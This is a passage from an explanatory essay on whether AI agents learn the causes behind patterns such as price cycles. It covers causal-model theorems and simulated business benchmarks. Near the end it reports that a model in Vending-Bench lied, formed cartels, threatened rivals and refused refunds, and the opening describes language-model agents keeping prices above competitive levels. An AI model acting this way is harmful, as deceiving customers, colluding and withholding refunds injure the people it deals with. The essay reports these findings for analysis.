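That is good evidence that the plans affect prices, but weaker evidence that fear of price wars explains the high prices. Even with the instructions that mentioned lower prices, the agents charged about 0.22 more than the competitive price, over five times the 0.039. The trials also measured how adding a warning in periods 2 to 13 changed the very next price, and that effect could grow or fade over 300 periods. Removing price-war warnings from runs that contained them would test more directly how much they had contributed.

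In another of the paper's experiments, Fish and colleagues changed the instructions that mentioned lower prices, telling the agent to prefer earlier profits to later ones. This ought to make retaliation less of a deterrent. The agents' plans became 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars, yet the average price hardly changed, at 1.685 compared with 1.689. The researchers suggest that mentioning the future made the model consider it more, which offset the instruction to discount it.

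The prices show some signs of retaliation. With the profit-focused instructions, a rival's price cut of 0.10 in one period was followed by a cut of about 0.01 by the agent in the next. If the rival kept its price down, the estimates imply a total response of about 0.02. The response was weaker with the other instructions. These are associations from ordinary play, and they suggest that the agents retaliate mildly at most, though an agent might still avoid cutting its price because it expects stronger retaliation.

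A customer who saw only high, steady prices could not tell whether the sellers had misread their experiments, were wary of a price war or had made a secret agreement. The cause matters to anyone who wants lower prices. When the sellers that ignored each other experimented at random, their prices fell back to about 0.41, almost the competitive price. Language-model agents still charged well above the competitive price when their instructions suggested "risky or aggressive options" for gathering data and reminded them that lower prices sell more.

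## Must an agent that copes with change have learned the cause?

The Wednesday rule fails when the price jump moves to another day. An agent that never failed in this way would immediately switch to the best day to order when told that the delivery had moved to Monday, or that the sellers had picked a new day for their joint rise. It might do this with only a large collection of good rules, even though it would seem to know why the price falls.

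Richens and Everitt proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent needs a causal model to have this kind of robustness. Researchers already knew that a causal model is enough, because an agent that has one can work out the best decision after a change. Whether an agent needs one was less clear, since neural networks can exploit many other kinds of structure in their training data.

### The theorem and its assumptions

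The theorem concerns a single decision. A set of variables describes the environment, and the agent may observe some of them. The shifts are "local interventions", which reset a variable or remap its values without reference to any other variable, such as moving the delivery to Monday or delaying every delivery by two days. A shift can also be a mixture of several local interventions, each happening with a stated probability.

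If an agent's regret is at most δ under every such shift, its choices across the shifts determine an approximate causal model of everything that affects its payoff, including variables it never observes. The model specifies which variables directly cause which others, and with what probabilities. It is exact when δ is zero. When δ is small, the worst-case error in each probability grows in proportion to δ, and the model may omit weak causal links. Conversely, an agent whose causal model contains small errors can find decisions whose regret is proportional to those errors.

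The result depends on three main assumptions:

- The decision does not affect the environment. The buying agent's choice of day can determine which price it pays, but not what the prices are.
- The best policy depends on the environment. If one policy were best everywhere, an agent could follow it without learning anything.
- Someone tells the agent which shift has occurred.

The assumption about the best policy explains why some robust rules need no causal knowledge. A driver in Perth who compares today's price with tomorrow's does best to buy on the cheaper day, whatever sets the prices, so the theorem implies nothing about what that driver knows.

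Telling the agent about the shift makes its task easier, but the conclusion also holds for agents that aren't told. An agent that copes with unannounced shifts could also cope with announced ones by ignoring the announcement, so it needs at least as much knowledge. Richens and Everitt compare the announced case to a doctor who moves to a ward where every patient has received a particular treatment. The doctor can't learn by making random decisions there. To judge the patients' risks well, the doctor must already know how the treatment affects diseases and how those diseases produce symptoms.

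The theorem also has rare exceptions, because a variable can affect the payoff without ever affecting the best decision. For example, an agent that minimizes its average cost can ignore a factor that makes prices more erratic but leaves their averages unchanged.

### Reading the cause from the agent's choices

The proof works by finding the point at which the agent's best choice changes. Suppose the buying agent can order only on Wednesday or Thursday and must choose before it sees any of the week's prices. Wednesday is cheaper by 18 if the price jumps on Thursday, while Thursday is cheaper by 3 if the price jumps on Monday.

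An observer knows these payoffs but not whether the jump follows the delivery. Let r be the probability that moving the delivery to Monday also moves the jump to Monday, rather than leaving it on Thursday. Then r is 0 under A, the sellers' joint price rise, and 1 under B, the stock clearance. A value in between would mean that the clearance sets the price only in some weeks.

The observer now tells the agent that the delivery will come on Monday with probability q and otherwise on Thursday. The jump comes on Monday with probability qr, so the expected advantage of ordering on Wednesday is

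18(1 − qr) − 3qr = 18 − 21qr.

Under A, the advantage is always 18, so the agent orders on Wednesday whatever q is. Under B, the advantage reaches zero at q = 18/21, or about 0.857, and above that value the agent should order on Thursday. If the agent instead switches at 0.952, the observer can calculate that r is 18/(21 × 0.952), or 0.9.

When r is below 0.857, the agent orders on Wednesday even if the delivery is certain to come on Monday. The observer then needs a different mixture. With probability q the delivery moves to Monday, and otherwise something forces the jump itself to Monday. Thursday is the better choice when q is 0, and Wednesday becomes better at

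q = 1/(7(1 − r)),

which is 1/7 if r is 0 and 2/7 if r is 0.5. Richens and Everitt show that some intervention will always reverse the choice, because no single decision is best in every environment. The observer can repeat the procedure for each variable while holding the others fixed, and so recover the whole model.

An agent with some regret may switch too early or too late. Suppose B is true and the agent may lose up to 1 per unit compared with the better of the two days. It can switch anywhere between q = 0.81 and q = 0.90, and an observer who assumes it is optimal may estimate r as low as 0.947 instead of 1. If it may lose up to 2, the estimate can fall to 0.9, so doubling the regret roughly doubles the error. If it may lose up to 3, it can order on Wednesday every week under either A or B, and an observer may be unable to tell from its choices which is true. The theorem is therefore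 informative only when the permitted regret is small compared with what the agent could lose by choosing badly.

Richens and Everitt tested the method on simulated agents in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with two possible decisions and two hidden yes-or-no variables. They measured errors in the recovered causal links and probabilities at different levels of regret, and compared them with random guessing. The test showed that the method can recover a causal model from decisions alone, but the conditions were favourable. The observer knew the payoffs, could ask what the agent would do under any mixture, and had a complete list of the variables, which nobody has for a real market.

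### When the order itself moves the price

The theorem doesn't cover C, where the day the agent orders determines the day of the jump. The decision then affects the environment and, through it, the payoff. Researchers call such decisions mediated, and most real control problems involve them.

Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that agents that can adapt to shifts must have learned the causal model under mediation too. Their May 2025 workshop paper, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks*, presents an earlier version of the result and lists the assumptions in detail.

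The workshop paper illustrates its method with an agent that earns 1 if its decision, 0 or 1, matches a variable X, and nothing otherwise. The decision also affects a variable Z, and an observer wants to know whether Z affects X. The observer sets Z to 0 with probability q and otherwise sets X to 1. If p is the unknown probability that X is 0 when Z is 0, deciding 0 earns pq on average and deciding 1 earns 1 − pq. The agent switches decisions at q = 5/7, where these averages are equal, so p must be 0.7. When the observer sets Z to 1 instead, the same method gives a different probability, 0.1, so Z affects X.

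In this version, the observer must already know what the decision directly affects, and with what probabilities. Under C, the order directly affects the day of the jump. The observer would have to start with the fact that separates C from A and B, so the result doesn't establish that a robust buyer must have discovered its own influence on the price. The workshop paper also requires the agent to be optimal under every shift, not just to have low regret, and its method's running time grows exponentially with the number of variables.

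In the simple form of C, the agent's choice of day couldn't reveal its influence anyway, because every day costs the same and so no rule has any regret.

The agent's choices can reveal more in the milder case, where the price without the agent is 102 on Wednesday and 108 on Thursday. Each unit the agent orders adds s to that day's price. The cheapest plan for 70 units buys 35 + 1.5/s of them on Wednesday, so an observer who sees 40 units bought that day and knows that the agent is optimal can infer that s is 0.3. An agent that had settled on the stable split of 45 and 25 would pay only 15 a week more, or 0.2% of its bill. But the same calculation from 45 units would give 0.15, half the true value, so a very small regret is compatible with a large error in the estimate of the agent's influence.

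### Many goals in an unchanging market

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, study agents whose actions do change the environment. They replace the earlier theorem's varied shifts with varied goals. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current one. Each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A "world model" here is an estimate of those probabilities.

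A goal is a sequence of up to n steps, or a choice between several such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine through a series of actions or find an engineer and report the fault. The agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

The proof uses goals that force the agent to commit to a prediction. Suppose that, in a random version of C, an order triggers a price jump with probability 0.8. The agent must place 100 orders, and its first action commits it to getting either at most k jumps or more than k. A good agent commits to "more than k" when k is small and to "at most k" when k is large, and it should switch near k = 80. As in the earlier proof, an observer can use the switch point to estimate the probability, here 0.8, even if the agent never reports it.

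If P is the true probability of a transition, the error in the recovered estimate is at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

With a failure rate of 10%, the limits are as follows:

| Longest goal, in steps | Largest error if P = 0.5 | Largest error if P = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.745 | 0.148 |
| 11 | 0.236 | 0.047 |
| 101 | 0.075 | 0.015 |
| 1,001 | 0.024 | 0.005 |

An agent that handles goals of 101 steps must therefore contain a fairly accurate estimate of a 50% probability. It needn't distinguish an event with a 1% chance from one that never happens, because the possible error is larger than 1%. Even an agent with a high failure rate must have an accurate model if its goals are long enough. In experiments by Richens and colleagues, the average error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the longest goal length that the agent could handle with an average regret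 of 4% or less. The method also recovered accurate models from agents that seriously violated the theorem's assumptions about competence.

A second theorem in the paper shows, however, that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action need not contain any information about the size of the probabilities, even if it is optimal. Suppose it wants a discount today and can order from either of two suppliers. It should choose the first whether their chances of giving a discount are 0.9 and 0.2 or 0.3 and 0.1. We can tell from its choice which supplier is more likely to give a discount, but almost nothing else about the probabilities.

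This helps to explain the weakness of an older result, the good regulator theorem of 1970. Richens and Everitt point out that the theorem shows only that some optimal controller is a fixed function of the system's state, and that function could be trivial. People often cite it as proof of a stronger claim, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of that system. A thermostat that turns on the heating below 20 degrees controls the temperature well in most rooms, but it contains no estimate of how fast any room warms up.

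The general-agents theorem covers the consequences of the agent's own orders, the part of C that Richens and Everitt's first theorem leaves out. But it assumes that these consequences never change, so it doesn't imply that the agent knows what would happen if the supplier changed its delivery day. Ceriscioli and Mohan give the example of an agent that controls a farm's irrigation. In the rainy season the soil is already wet, so irrigation has no visible effect on its moisture. A model recovered from two rainy days would show no link between irrigation and moisture, and would be wrong in the dry season.

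### Average performance and hidden causes

Results of this kind are called selection theorems. They aim to prove that agents selected by some criterion must have some property, such as a world model (*An Illustrated Summary of “Robust Agents Learn Causal World Model”*). *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves several under weaker assumptions about performance. The agent can choose at random, and it can do badly on some goals as long as its average regret over the whole set is low.

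Nayebi treats each goal as a bet with two sides. If one side wins with probability 0.8 and the other with probability 0.2, an agent that picks the worse side with probability w has a regret of 0.75w, measured as a share of the best possible success rate. An agent with an average regret of 3% on such bets picks the worse side 4% of the time. If the chances are 0.51 and 0.49, an agent with the same regret picks the worse side about 76% of the time. An agent with low regret must therefore have learned the differences that matter to its results, but it may not have learned small ones.

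When the agent observes the full state of its environment, the approximate probabilities of what follows each action can again be inferred from these bets. Because the assumption is weaker, the guarantee now limits only the average error across all transitions, so the estimate for any particular transition could be poor.

The conclusion changes more when part of the environment is hidden. The buying agent sees prices but not the sellers' discussions or the supplier's warehouse. Different hidden processes can produce the same behaviour on every goal up to a given length, so low regret no longer determines which process is present. Low regret does require the agent to remember enough to distinguish two histories if they lead to clearly different predictions about something the goals test. An agent that faces some periods with a Thursday jump and others with a Monday jump must remember something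 about which period it is in. It need not distinguish A from B if both lead to the same predictions in every situation that its goals test.

An agent with all this knowledge still can't answer some causal questions. Suppose that Tuesday orders and Wednesday orders each receive a discount in half of all weeks. An agent could know both probabilities exactly and still not know whether, in a week when its Wednesday order got no discount, a Tuesday order would have got one. This is a counterfactual question, about what would have happened if something had been different. Nayebi proves that knowing the effects of every action isn't generally enough to answer such questions. Nor is it generally enough to work out how variables affect one another within the same period, such as whether a price cut prompted the supplier's email that day or the other way round.

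If nobody announces the shift, an agent with a causal model can still use its model by keeping track of which shifts are likely. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) develops a method in which the agent holds a joint belief about the current state of the environment and the shift that has occurred. In the constructed market, let p be the agent's probability that the jump has moved from Thursday to Monday. The expected price is then 102 + 12p for a Wednesday order and 111 − 9p for a Sunday order. These are the two best days, and the agent should switch from Wednesday to Sunday when p exceeds 3/7. The expected price of the better choice follows one straight line up to that point and another after it. The paper proves that the value of the best plan keeps this piecewise linear form over any fixed number of steps, so planners can use existing methods for problems with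 hidden states.

### What an agent's success does and does not imply

The theorems all require an agent to do well across many shifts or many goals, so they don't show that an agent that succeeds in one steady market must have learned the cause. Eight weeks of good Wednesday orders don't meet either condition. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent that copes with a smaller set of shifts will have learned part of the causal model. For example, a buyer that responds correctly whenever the delivery day moves may know nothing about what would happen if a rival supplier entered the market.

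A long run of successful adaptation is also weaker evidence that an agent has learned the cause if it retrains after each change. It can reach a good policy by collecting new prices, without knowing beforehand what the change would do. The agent that averages prices by weekday does this, but only after some bad orders. The theorems assume that the agent's policy is already good in the shifted market, so they don't count losses while it learns. An observer has to look at the agent's first decision after the change to find out whether it knew the cause in advance.

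An agent also need not be able to state what an observer can recover from its behaviour. Under B, a programmer could give the buying agent a seven-row table that lists each possible delivery day and, as the order day, the day before it. The table contains the fact that the price depends on the delivery day, and the agent would handle every change of delivery day correctly. But the table contains nothing about stock or clearance, so the agent couldn't say why the price falls.

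Richens and Everitt are more hopeful about such cases. AlphaFold, an AI system they discuss, accurately predicts the shapes of proteins but, according to research they cite, has not improved understanding of how proteins fold. Their theorem implies that if a system is robust enough, people can extract an interpretable causal model from its decisions, even if the system can't explain those decisions. They conclude that robust control requires "understanding", by which they mean having learned a causal model. The seven-row table would count as partial understanding on this definition, since it encodes the effect of one variable. Someone who thinks that understanding requires an explanation could accept the theorem without calling a learned causal model "understanding".

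The theorems also don't show how an agent could learn the model. Training in many environments rewards causal knowledge, but an agent can't learn from it what the training data don't contain. Suppose an agent has only the original price history, which fits A and B equally well, and then hears that the delivery has moved to Monday. Under A it should still order on Wednesday, and a Sunday order would cost 9 more per unit. Under B it should order on Sunday, and a Wednesday order would cost 12 more. To minimize its worst-case expected regret, it should order on Wednesday with probability 3/7 and on Sunday with probability 4/7. Its expected regret is then 36/7 per unit, or 360 a week, whichever cause is real.

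No training method can guarantee less than that from the price history alone. To choose correctly under both causes, the agent would need more information, such as the price in a week when the delivery day differed from the sellers' chosen day.

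## What do tests of current AI agents show?

To test directly whether an agent has learned a pattern without its cause, testers could put it in a simulated market where prices are lowest on the same day each week and let it find that day. They would then move the delivery or the sellers' price rise to another day, and record when the agent next orders and why it thinks the price is low. Three tests from 2026 come fairly close, because they put language-model agents in charge of simulated businesses that contain hidden regularities. But they score money and business skills, not explanations, so readers have to infer what the agents understood from their spending, forecasts and code.

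### A company with a hidden calendar

CEO-Bench, the 500-day simulation of a software company, starts each agent with $1 million. The expected number of new customers from each customer group on a given day is

reputation × room left in the market × calendar × economy × social media × demand surges × (customers from advertising + customers from word of mouth).

The simulator draws the actual number at random around this value. The calendar factor rises and falls in a cycle that the agent can't see. The economy follows its own wave with random shocks, and the agent gets only delayed averages of it. Reputation depends on the company's customer satisfaction, and the social media factor depends on how people react to the agent's posts.

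A run of weeks in which advertising works well can therefore have several causes. If the cause is the calendar or the economy, the agent can't influence it and can advertise more while the good weeks last. If the cause is a good reputation, an agent that cuts customer support to pay for the extra advertising may end the good weeks.

Customers' usage also varies with a weekly multiplier. For most purposes, an agent can respond to this pattern without knowing its cause. Usage beyond what the company's servers can handle lowers quality and makes outages more likely. An agent that knows when usage peaks can buy enough capacity in time to prevent this.

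The researchers ran 16 models three times each and ranked them by their best run. Claude Fable 5 finished with $12.63 million, GPT-5.6 Sol with $11.31 million and Claude Opus 4.8 with $2.40 million. The other 13 ended below the $1 million they started with, and four of them went bankrupt in every run.

A fixed rule with no language model beat them all, with $15.76 million. It sets its prices once, serves a single customer group and spends $6,000 a day improving the product for that group. From day 20 it also spends $750 a day on advertising. It adjusts server capacity to recent usage by at most one step a week and ignores the calendar.

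The fixed rule always advertises on the best channel for its customer group, which it looks up in the simulator's own table, while the agents have to discover it. The researchers also picked this rule as the best of 24 on the same random seed that they used to score the models, so its score is probably inflated, like that of the best calendar rule for stocks. The result shows that a program can earn more than any of these agents without representing why customers come or go, if its designers supply the right settings, but this doesn't mean that an agent that starts without this information should use a fixed rule.

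The models' scores are also unstable. Three models beat the rule in an earlier version of the study, which The Decoder covered in *Only three AI models finished above starting capital in a 500-day startup*.

| | Best final cash, earlier version | Best final cash, later version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $47.15 million | $12.63 million |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $27.8 million | $2.40 million |
| GPT-5.5 | $21.3 million | $0.03 million |
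| Fixed rule | $15.76 million | $15.76 million |

The rule's score is the same in both versions, so whatever changed apparently affected only the models. Results vary widely within the later version too. On the same random seed, GPT-5.6 Sol made $11.31 million in one run and went bankrupt around day 190 in the other two. With three runs per model, small differences in rank mean little.

### Do better agents understand the company?

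The researchers looked for behaviour that might explain why some models did better. For example, they measured the share of each group's advertising money that went to the channel that actually worked best for that group. An agent choosing at random would send 20% there. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 sent more than that, while Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Grok 4.20 sent less.

This measure is closer to causal knowledge than a weekday average is, because the agent decides how much to spend on each channel and then sees how many customers arrive. The buying agent lacks this kind of evidence until it places a Wednesday order. But the hidden calendar can still mislead an agent that tries the channels one after another. In an invented example, channel X brings 10 customers per $1,000 in an average week and channel Y brings 12. If the agent tries X when the calendar factor is 1.3 and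 Y when it is 0.8, it gets 13 customers from X and 9.6 from Y, and picks the worse channel. If it had tried both in the same good week, it would have gotten 13 from X and 15.6 from Y.

Each week, the agents also had to forecast their cash four weeks ahead. In the first four weeks, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller percentage errors than the same three weaker models. The researchers take this as a sign that the two models better understood how the simulated world works. They may be right, but a good forecast needs only a stable relation between past and future, as the buying agent's weekday averages show. An agent's own decisions also strongly affect its cash balance, so an agent that spends the same amount every week will find its balance easier to predict than one that keeps changing its plans, whatever either understands about customers.

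Another measure concerns a rival company, and it resembles cause C because the agent's own decisions produce part of the pattern. The rival occasionally improves its product, which raises the quality that customers expect. Each increase is the larger of a random amount and a random fraction of the agent's general product improvements that the rival has not yet matched. In the standard settings, the fraction is between 20% and 50%. If the random amount is 2 points and the fraction is 35%, an agent with 4 points of unmatched improvements faces an increase of 2 points, while an agent with 10 faces an increase of 3.5.

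An agent that treats the jumps as outside events might respond with more general improvements and so make later jumps larger. Improvements aimed at a single customer group are harder for the rival to copy. Claude Fable 5 put 88% of its development money into these targeted improvements and Claude Opus 4.8 put in 51%, compared with 25% for Qwen 3.7 Max, 19% for GLM 5.1 and 11% for Grok 4.20. The researchers again take this as evidence that stronger models understand more about the company's world.

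The fixed rule casts doubt on that interpretation. Whenever it has enough cash, it spends $6,000 a day on targeted development and $200 on general development, so about 97% of its development money is targeted. All of its advertising money goes to the best channel. It would match or beat every model on both measures, yet it contains no representation of the rival. A model could have arrived at the same spending either by working out how the rival reacts or by noticing that fewer cancellations followed targeted spending.

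The researchers also counted how often the agents used the word "if" in their planning notes, since the stronger runs contained more plans for different scenarios. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 used it more than the weaker models. This is weak evidence that they understood causes, because an agent can follow a rule such as "If cash falls below $500,000, cut advertising" without any idea why cash might fall.

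### Two scripts for predicting cancellations

The agents' code shows more about how they reached their decisions. On day 231 of its best run, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote a script to predict how many customers would cancel the following week. The script grouped customers by the day they had joined and their subscription plan, labelling those who had joined by day 70 "loyal" and the latest joiners "marg" (presumably short for marginal). It then counted how many in each group had renewed or cancelled when their latest payments fell due.

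| Group | Due to renew | Cancelled | Cancellation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyal, plan A | 3,301 | 2,353 | 71.3% |
| Loyal, plan B | 680 | 20 | 2.9% |
| Marg, plan A | 10,613 | 10,613 | 100.0% |
| Marg, plan B | 1,405 | 676 | 48.1% |

The script applied these rates to the customers due to renew the next week and estimated about $142,000 in subscription income, or about $90,000 in a worse case. For groups of 50 or fewer customers, it used a default rate.

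This pattern is usable and more detailed than a single average. Early joiners cancelled less often on both plans. The simulator's rules suggest at least two reasons. Customers who have subscribed for longer think slightly better of the product, and the most demanding customers tend to leave first, so those who remain are easier to please. The agent can forecast next week's income without knowing which reason matters more, but it would need to know before paying late joiners to stay. A discount that kept them for three months might win them over if time as a subscriber matters more, but if early joiners are simply less demanding, most late joiners would leave when the discount ended.

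The difference between the plans has the same problem. Customers in the simulator choose their own plans according to their budgets and expectations, so the two plans attract different kinds of customers. If the 3,301 loyal customers on plan A had cancelled at plan B's rate, the company would have lost about 97 of them instead of 2,353, but moving everyone to plan B could produce a cancellation rate very different from plan B's current one.

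Cancellation rates may also depend on the agent's own decisions. The researchers report that Claude Opus 4.8 grew its company quickly at first, later turned to "harvesting" its customers, and had none left by the middle of the run. Lucas's objection applies here to a single company, because rates measured under one set of prices and quality levels may not hold under another.

A comment in the code calls the groups "hidden loyalty buckets", but the published code contains no explanation of why early joiners stay, so it doesn't show whether Claude Opus 4.8 had a correct explanation, a wrong one or none.

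Claude Fable 5 wrote a script on day 469 that comes closer to a causal model. It projected the company's cash to the end of the run, using renewal rates that depended on the quality of the AI model that powered the company's product. The plan was to run a high-quality model in most weeks, and for those weeks the script's central case used a renewal rate of 85% among customers due to pay. The plan for week 70 was to switch to a model that cost 40% as much to run, and the script used a renewal rate of only 8%.

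Week 70 was a good time to use the cheaper model because only 325 customers were due to pay, compared with 2,067 in week 68 and 2,300 in week 71. By the script's figures, the cheaper model would save about $138,000 in computing costs and lose about $39,000 in payments, a net gain of roughly $98,000. Customers pay every 30 days, so nobody who left in week 70 would have paid again before the run ended.

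This script resembles a causal model in Lange and Kording's sense because it has a separate entry for what happens if the agent itself lowers quality. It also fits the simulator's rules, under which customers decide whether to stay when a payment is due. But the published code doesn't show where the 8% came from. Claude Fable 5 might have measured it in an earlier week when it ran a cheaper model, or it might have guessed. A buyer of computing power who had only learned the rule "cut quality when few customers are due to pay" would also have made the same plan for week 70.

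### Learning from suppliers

Buying repeatedly from the same supplier is a simpler setting, and much closer to the buying agent's. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each. Each agent started with ¥100,000 and could run up to four shops at once. Customer demand depended on the weekday, the season and a calendar of promotions and disasters, among other things. The researchers used data from the Chinese shopping platforms Taobao and Tmall for 6,886 products and 576 suppliers.

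Fixed bargaining rules set every price a supplier offered and every concession it made. A language model only put these decisions into words, so an agent couldn't get a better price by confusing the model. Each supplier's behaviour therefore followed a stable mechanism that an agent could learn about through repeated dealings.

Most agents showed little sign of learning the price pattern. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 repeat purchases in which an agent bought the same item from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, the price paid did not clearly fall over the year. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview improved the most. Most of the researchers work for the team that develops the Qwen models, so an independent replication of that result would be valuable.

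The researchers conclude that most of the models are poor at learning from experience over a long period. The finding supports this, but could partly have other explanations. An agent that negotiates a price close to the supplier's limit on its first purchase has little room to improve. Bargaining also takes time. Each message uses 30 minutes of a ten-hour working day, so two more rounds with a supplier take a tenth of the day.

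Limited memory is another possible reason. When the record of an agent's earlier actions became too long, the test software deleted the oldest part. This happened 1,495 times in 90 runs, or about 17 times per run. The agent could keep up to 20 notes that survived these deletions. An agent that didn't write down what it had paid might have had to start the next negotiation from scratch, even if it had already worked out how low the supplier would go.

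Falling prices wouldn't have proved causal knowledge either. An agent could offer 2% less than last time on every repeat order and stop when the supplier refused. That rule would push prices down without any model of how the supplier decides.

In this test, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, turning its ¥100,000 into an average of ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding the roughly one in four suppliers that turn fraudulent. Claude Opus 4.7 was the best at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, yet finished in the middle of the field on profit.

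*RetailBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested for a mistake that comes from trusting a visible cue. Agents ran a supermarket for up to 180 days, with 96 products and a choice of five suppliers for each. An agent could see each supplier's prices but not the quality of its goods. Quality affected how many customers returned the goods and what reviews they wrote, and the agent could look up both the returns and the reviews.

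The agents tended to favour cheap suppliers and give too little weight to quality. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a product sells for 8 and returned goods are worthless. A supplier that charges 5 and has 13% of its goods returned yields a profit of 1.96 per unit, while one that charges 5.50 and has 2% returned yields 2.34. An agent that compares only prices will pick the worse supplier every time, and it can't discover the mistake from the price records.

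Only two of the seven models kept the shop open for all 180 days. GPT-5.5 did best, but its final net worth of 24,351 was less than the 30,000 it started with. The researchers compared the models with a hand-written "oracle" policy, which reached 131,510. Customers returned 2.0% of the goods sold under the oracle policy, 6.5% of those sold by GPT-5.5, and between 8.6% and 13.5% of those sold by each of the other models.

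This gap is hard to interpret because the oracle policy uses information from inside the simulator that the agents never get. Some of the gap comes from lacking that information, and some from worse decisions. Comparing the agents with an equally well-designed policy that used only what they could look up would separate the two. Zhang and colleagues also report each model's best run from up to three agent setups, so a typical run would probably do worse.

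Before 96.9% of its orders and price changes, GPT-5.5 had checked every category of information that the researchers considered essential, so its low score doesn't come from a failure to look things up. Grok-4.3 never checked all the categories before acting, and its shop closed after 58 days. Agents that checked more information generally did better, but GPT-5.5 still ended with less than a fifth of the oracle policy's net worth. It had seen the evidence about returns and reviews but didn't consistently use it to make good choices.

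### Why profit doesn't reveal what an agent knows

Suppose B, the stock clearance, is true in the constructed market and two agents buy there for 71 weeks, about as long as a CEO-Bench run. One knows that the price depends on the delivery day. The other averages the last eight weeks of prices for each weekday and orders on the cheapest day. After 35 weeks, the supplier announces that its delivery will move from Thursday to Monday. The agent that knows the cause switches from Wednesday to Sunday at once and saves 89,460 over the whole period, compared with paying 120 every week. The other keeps ordering on Wednesday for four more weeks, paying 12 more per unit. Ignoring noise, it saves 86,100, less than 4% below the first agent's total.

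Noise can hide a difference that small. With the daily price noise used earlier, a standard deviation of 6, each agent's total bill has a standard deviation of about 3,540 across runs. If each agent has three runs with separate random prices, the difference between their averages has a standard error of about 2,890, compared with a true difference of 3,360. The agent that doesn't know the cause would have the lower average bill about one time in eight.

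Other differences between agents can be much larger than this. In CEO-Bench, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse and took fewer actions per simulated day when the researchers ran them inside Claude Code and Codex, two widely used coding tools, instead of the test's own simple software. When a test stops also matters. In its best run, Claude Fable 5 had spent all but about $626,000 by day 30, so stopping then would have ranked it below an agent that had done very little. GPT-5.5 had $6.58 million partway through its best run and finished with about $33,000.

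Two agents can also earn similar amounts in very different ways. Claude Fable 5 kept a fairly small customer base until the last week, while GPT-5.6 Sol gained customers quickly and then let the number fall to zero by day 420. Their final cash differed by only about 10%, but it would be hard to name one thing about the company that both agents must have known to get these results.

The first order after the change separates these two agents much better than their total savings do, because one orders on Sunday and the other on Wednesday regardless of noise in the prices. A single change isn't enough, though. Under A, an agent should keep ordering on Wednesday when the delivery day changes, but an agent that ignored the announcement would do the same. The testers would need to move the delivery in some runs and the sellers' joint rise in others. An agent that knows the cause should respond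 to one of these changes and ignore the other.

Asking the agent for its reason could show whether it connects the price with old stock, which its choice of order day can't show. The answer shouldn't replace the behavioural test, because an agent can give a correct reason that played no part in its decision. The orbit experiments of Vafa and colleagues are a good model for such tests, because they tested the network on forces as well as positions. A business test could similarly ask for something the agent would get right only if it understood the cause, such as the price on each day of the first week after the delivery day changes.

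Newer models have earned higher profits, but those profits don't show whether the models understand their customers. Gizmodo's *AI Will Make a Perfect CEO One Day* reports that Claude Opus 5, which neither CEO-Bench nor RetailBench includes, earned more than any other model in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business run by the company Andon Labs. The model also lied, formed cartels with rivals, threatened them and refused to pay refunds. A cartel can keep prices high whether or not its members understand their customers, and refusing a refund leaves the agent with more money, just as a well-timed purchase can.

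## How can an agent find out why the pattern occurs?

Three causes fit the buying agent's records, and more weeks of the same records won't show which is right, so the agent has to do something new or look at something it hasn't recorded. Its cheapest experiment is to place one order on a Wednesday. A (the sellers' joint price rise) and B (the stock clearance) both predict a price of 102, while C (the agent's own order) predicts 120. The agent needs 70 units that week anyway, so the trial costs nothing extra under C and saves 1,260 under A or B.

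### What a trial order can show

Without noise, a single order would show whether C is true. With the usual noise, which has a standard deviation of 6, the agent needs a cut-off, and the natural choice is 111, halfway between the two predictions. Under A or B, the price exceeds 111 only if the noise adds more than 9, or 1.5 standard deviations, which happens 6.7% of the time. Under C, the price falls below 111 equally often. If the agent orders on two Wednesdays and averages the prices, the standard deviation falls to 6/√2, or about 4.2, and the error rate to 1.7%.

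The exact price is more informative than its side of the cut-off. A price x is

e^((111 − x)/2)

times as likely under A or B as under C. That is 90 times for a price of 102 but only about 4.5 times for 108, so an agent that paid 108 should try another Wednesday. The prices on the six days after the order help much less. Under C, each would be 3 lower than under A or B, and an agent that used all seven days would still err 5.3% of the time.

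The agent should choose the trial week at random. If it tries Wednesday in a week when the supplier has announced a sale, the sale may explain the low price. A coin toss has no connection with sales, holidays or anything else that affects the price.

A single surprise order can also mislead the agent if the supplier plans ahead. Suppose the supplier raises its price on Thursday mornings because it expects the agent's order that day. An unexpected Wednesday order would cost 102, and the agent would wrongly conclude that its orders don't affect the price. After a few more Wednesday orders, the supplier would expect them and start raising the price before them instead. To detect this, the agent has to keep ordering on Wednesdays for several weeks and check whether the price stays low.

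### Choosing a test for the decision

Repeating the trial can't distinguish A from B, because both predict the same price, but other tests can. In the table below, the agent orders on Thursdays as usual in every test except the trial order.

| Test | Under A | Under B | Under C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order on a Wednesday and note the price | 102 | 102 | 120 |
| Have the supplier's delivery moved to Monday and note Monday's price | 108 | 120 | 108 |
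| Note Thursday's price when a holiday delays the delivery to Friday | 120 | 99 | 120 |
| Check whether a rival with a different delivery day also raises its price on Thursday | Yes | No | No |

Moving the delivery is a weak test if the agent looks only at Monday's price, because A's and B's predictions for that day differ by 12, which leaves an error rate of 16%. Their predictions also differ by 9 or 12 on every other day, and using all seven prices reduces the error rate to 1.1%. The agent can observe these prices without buying at them.

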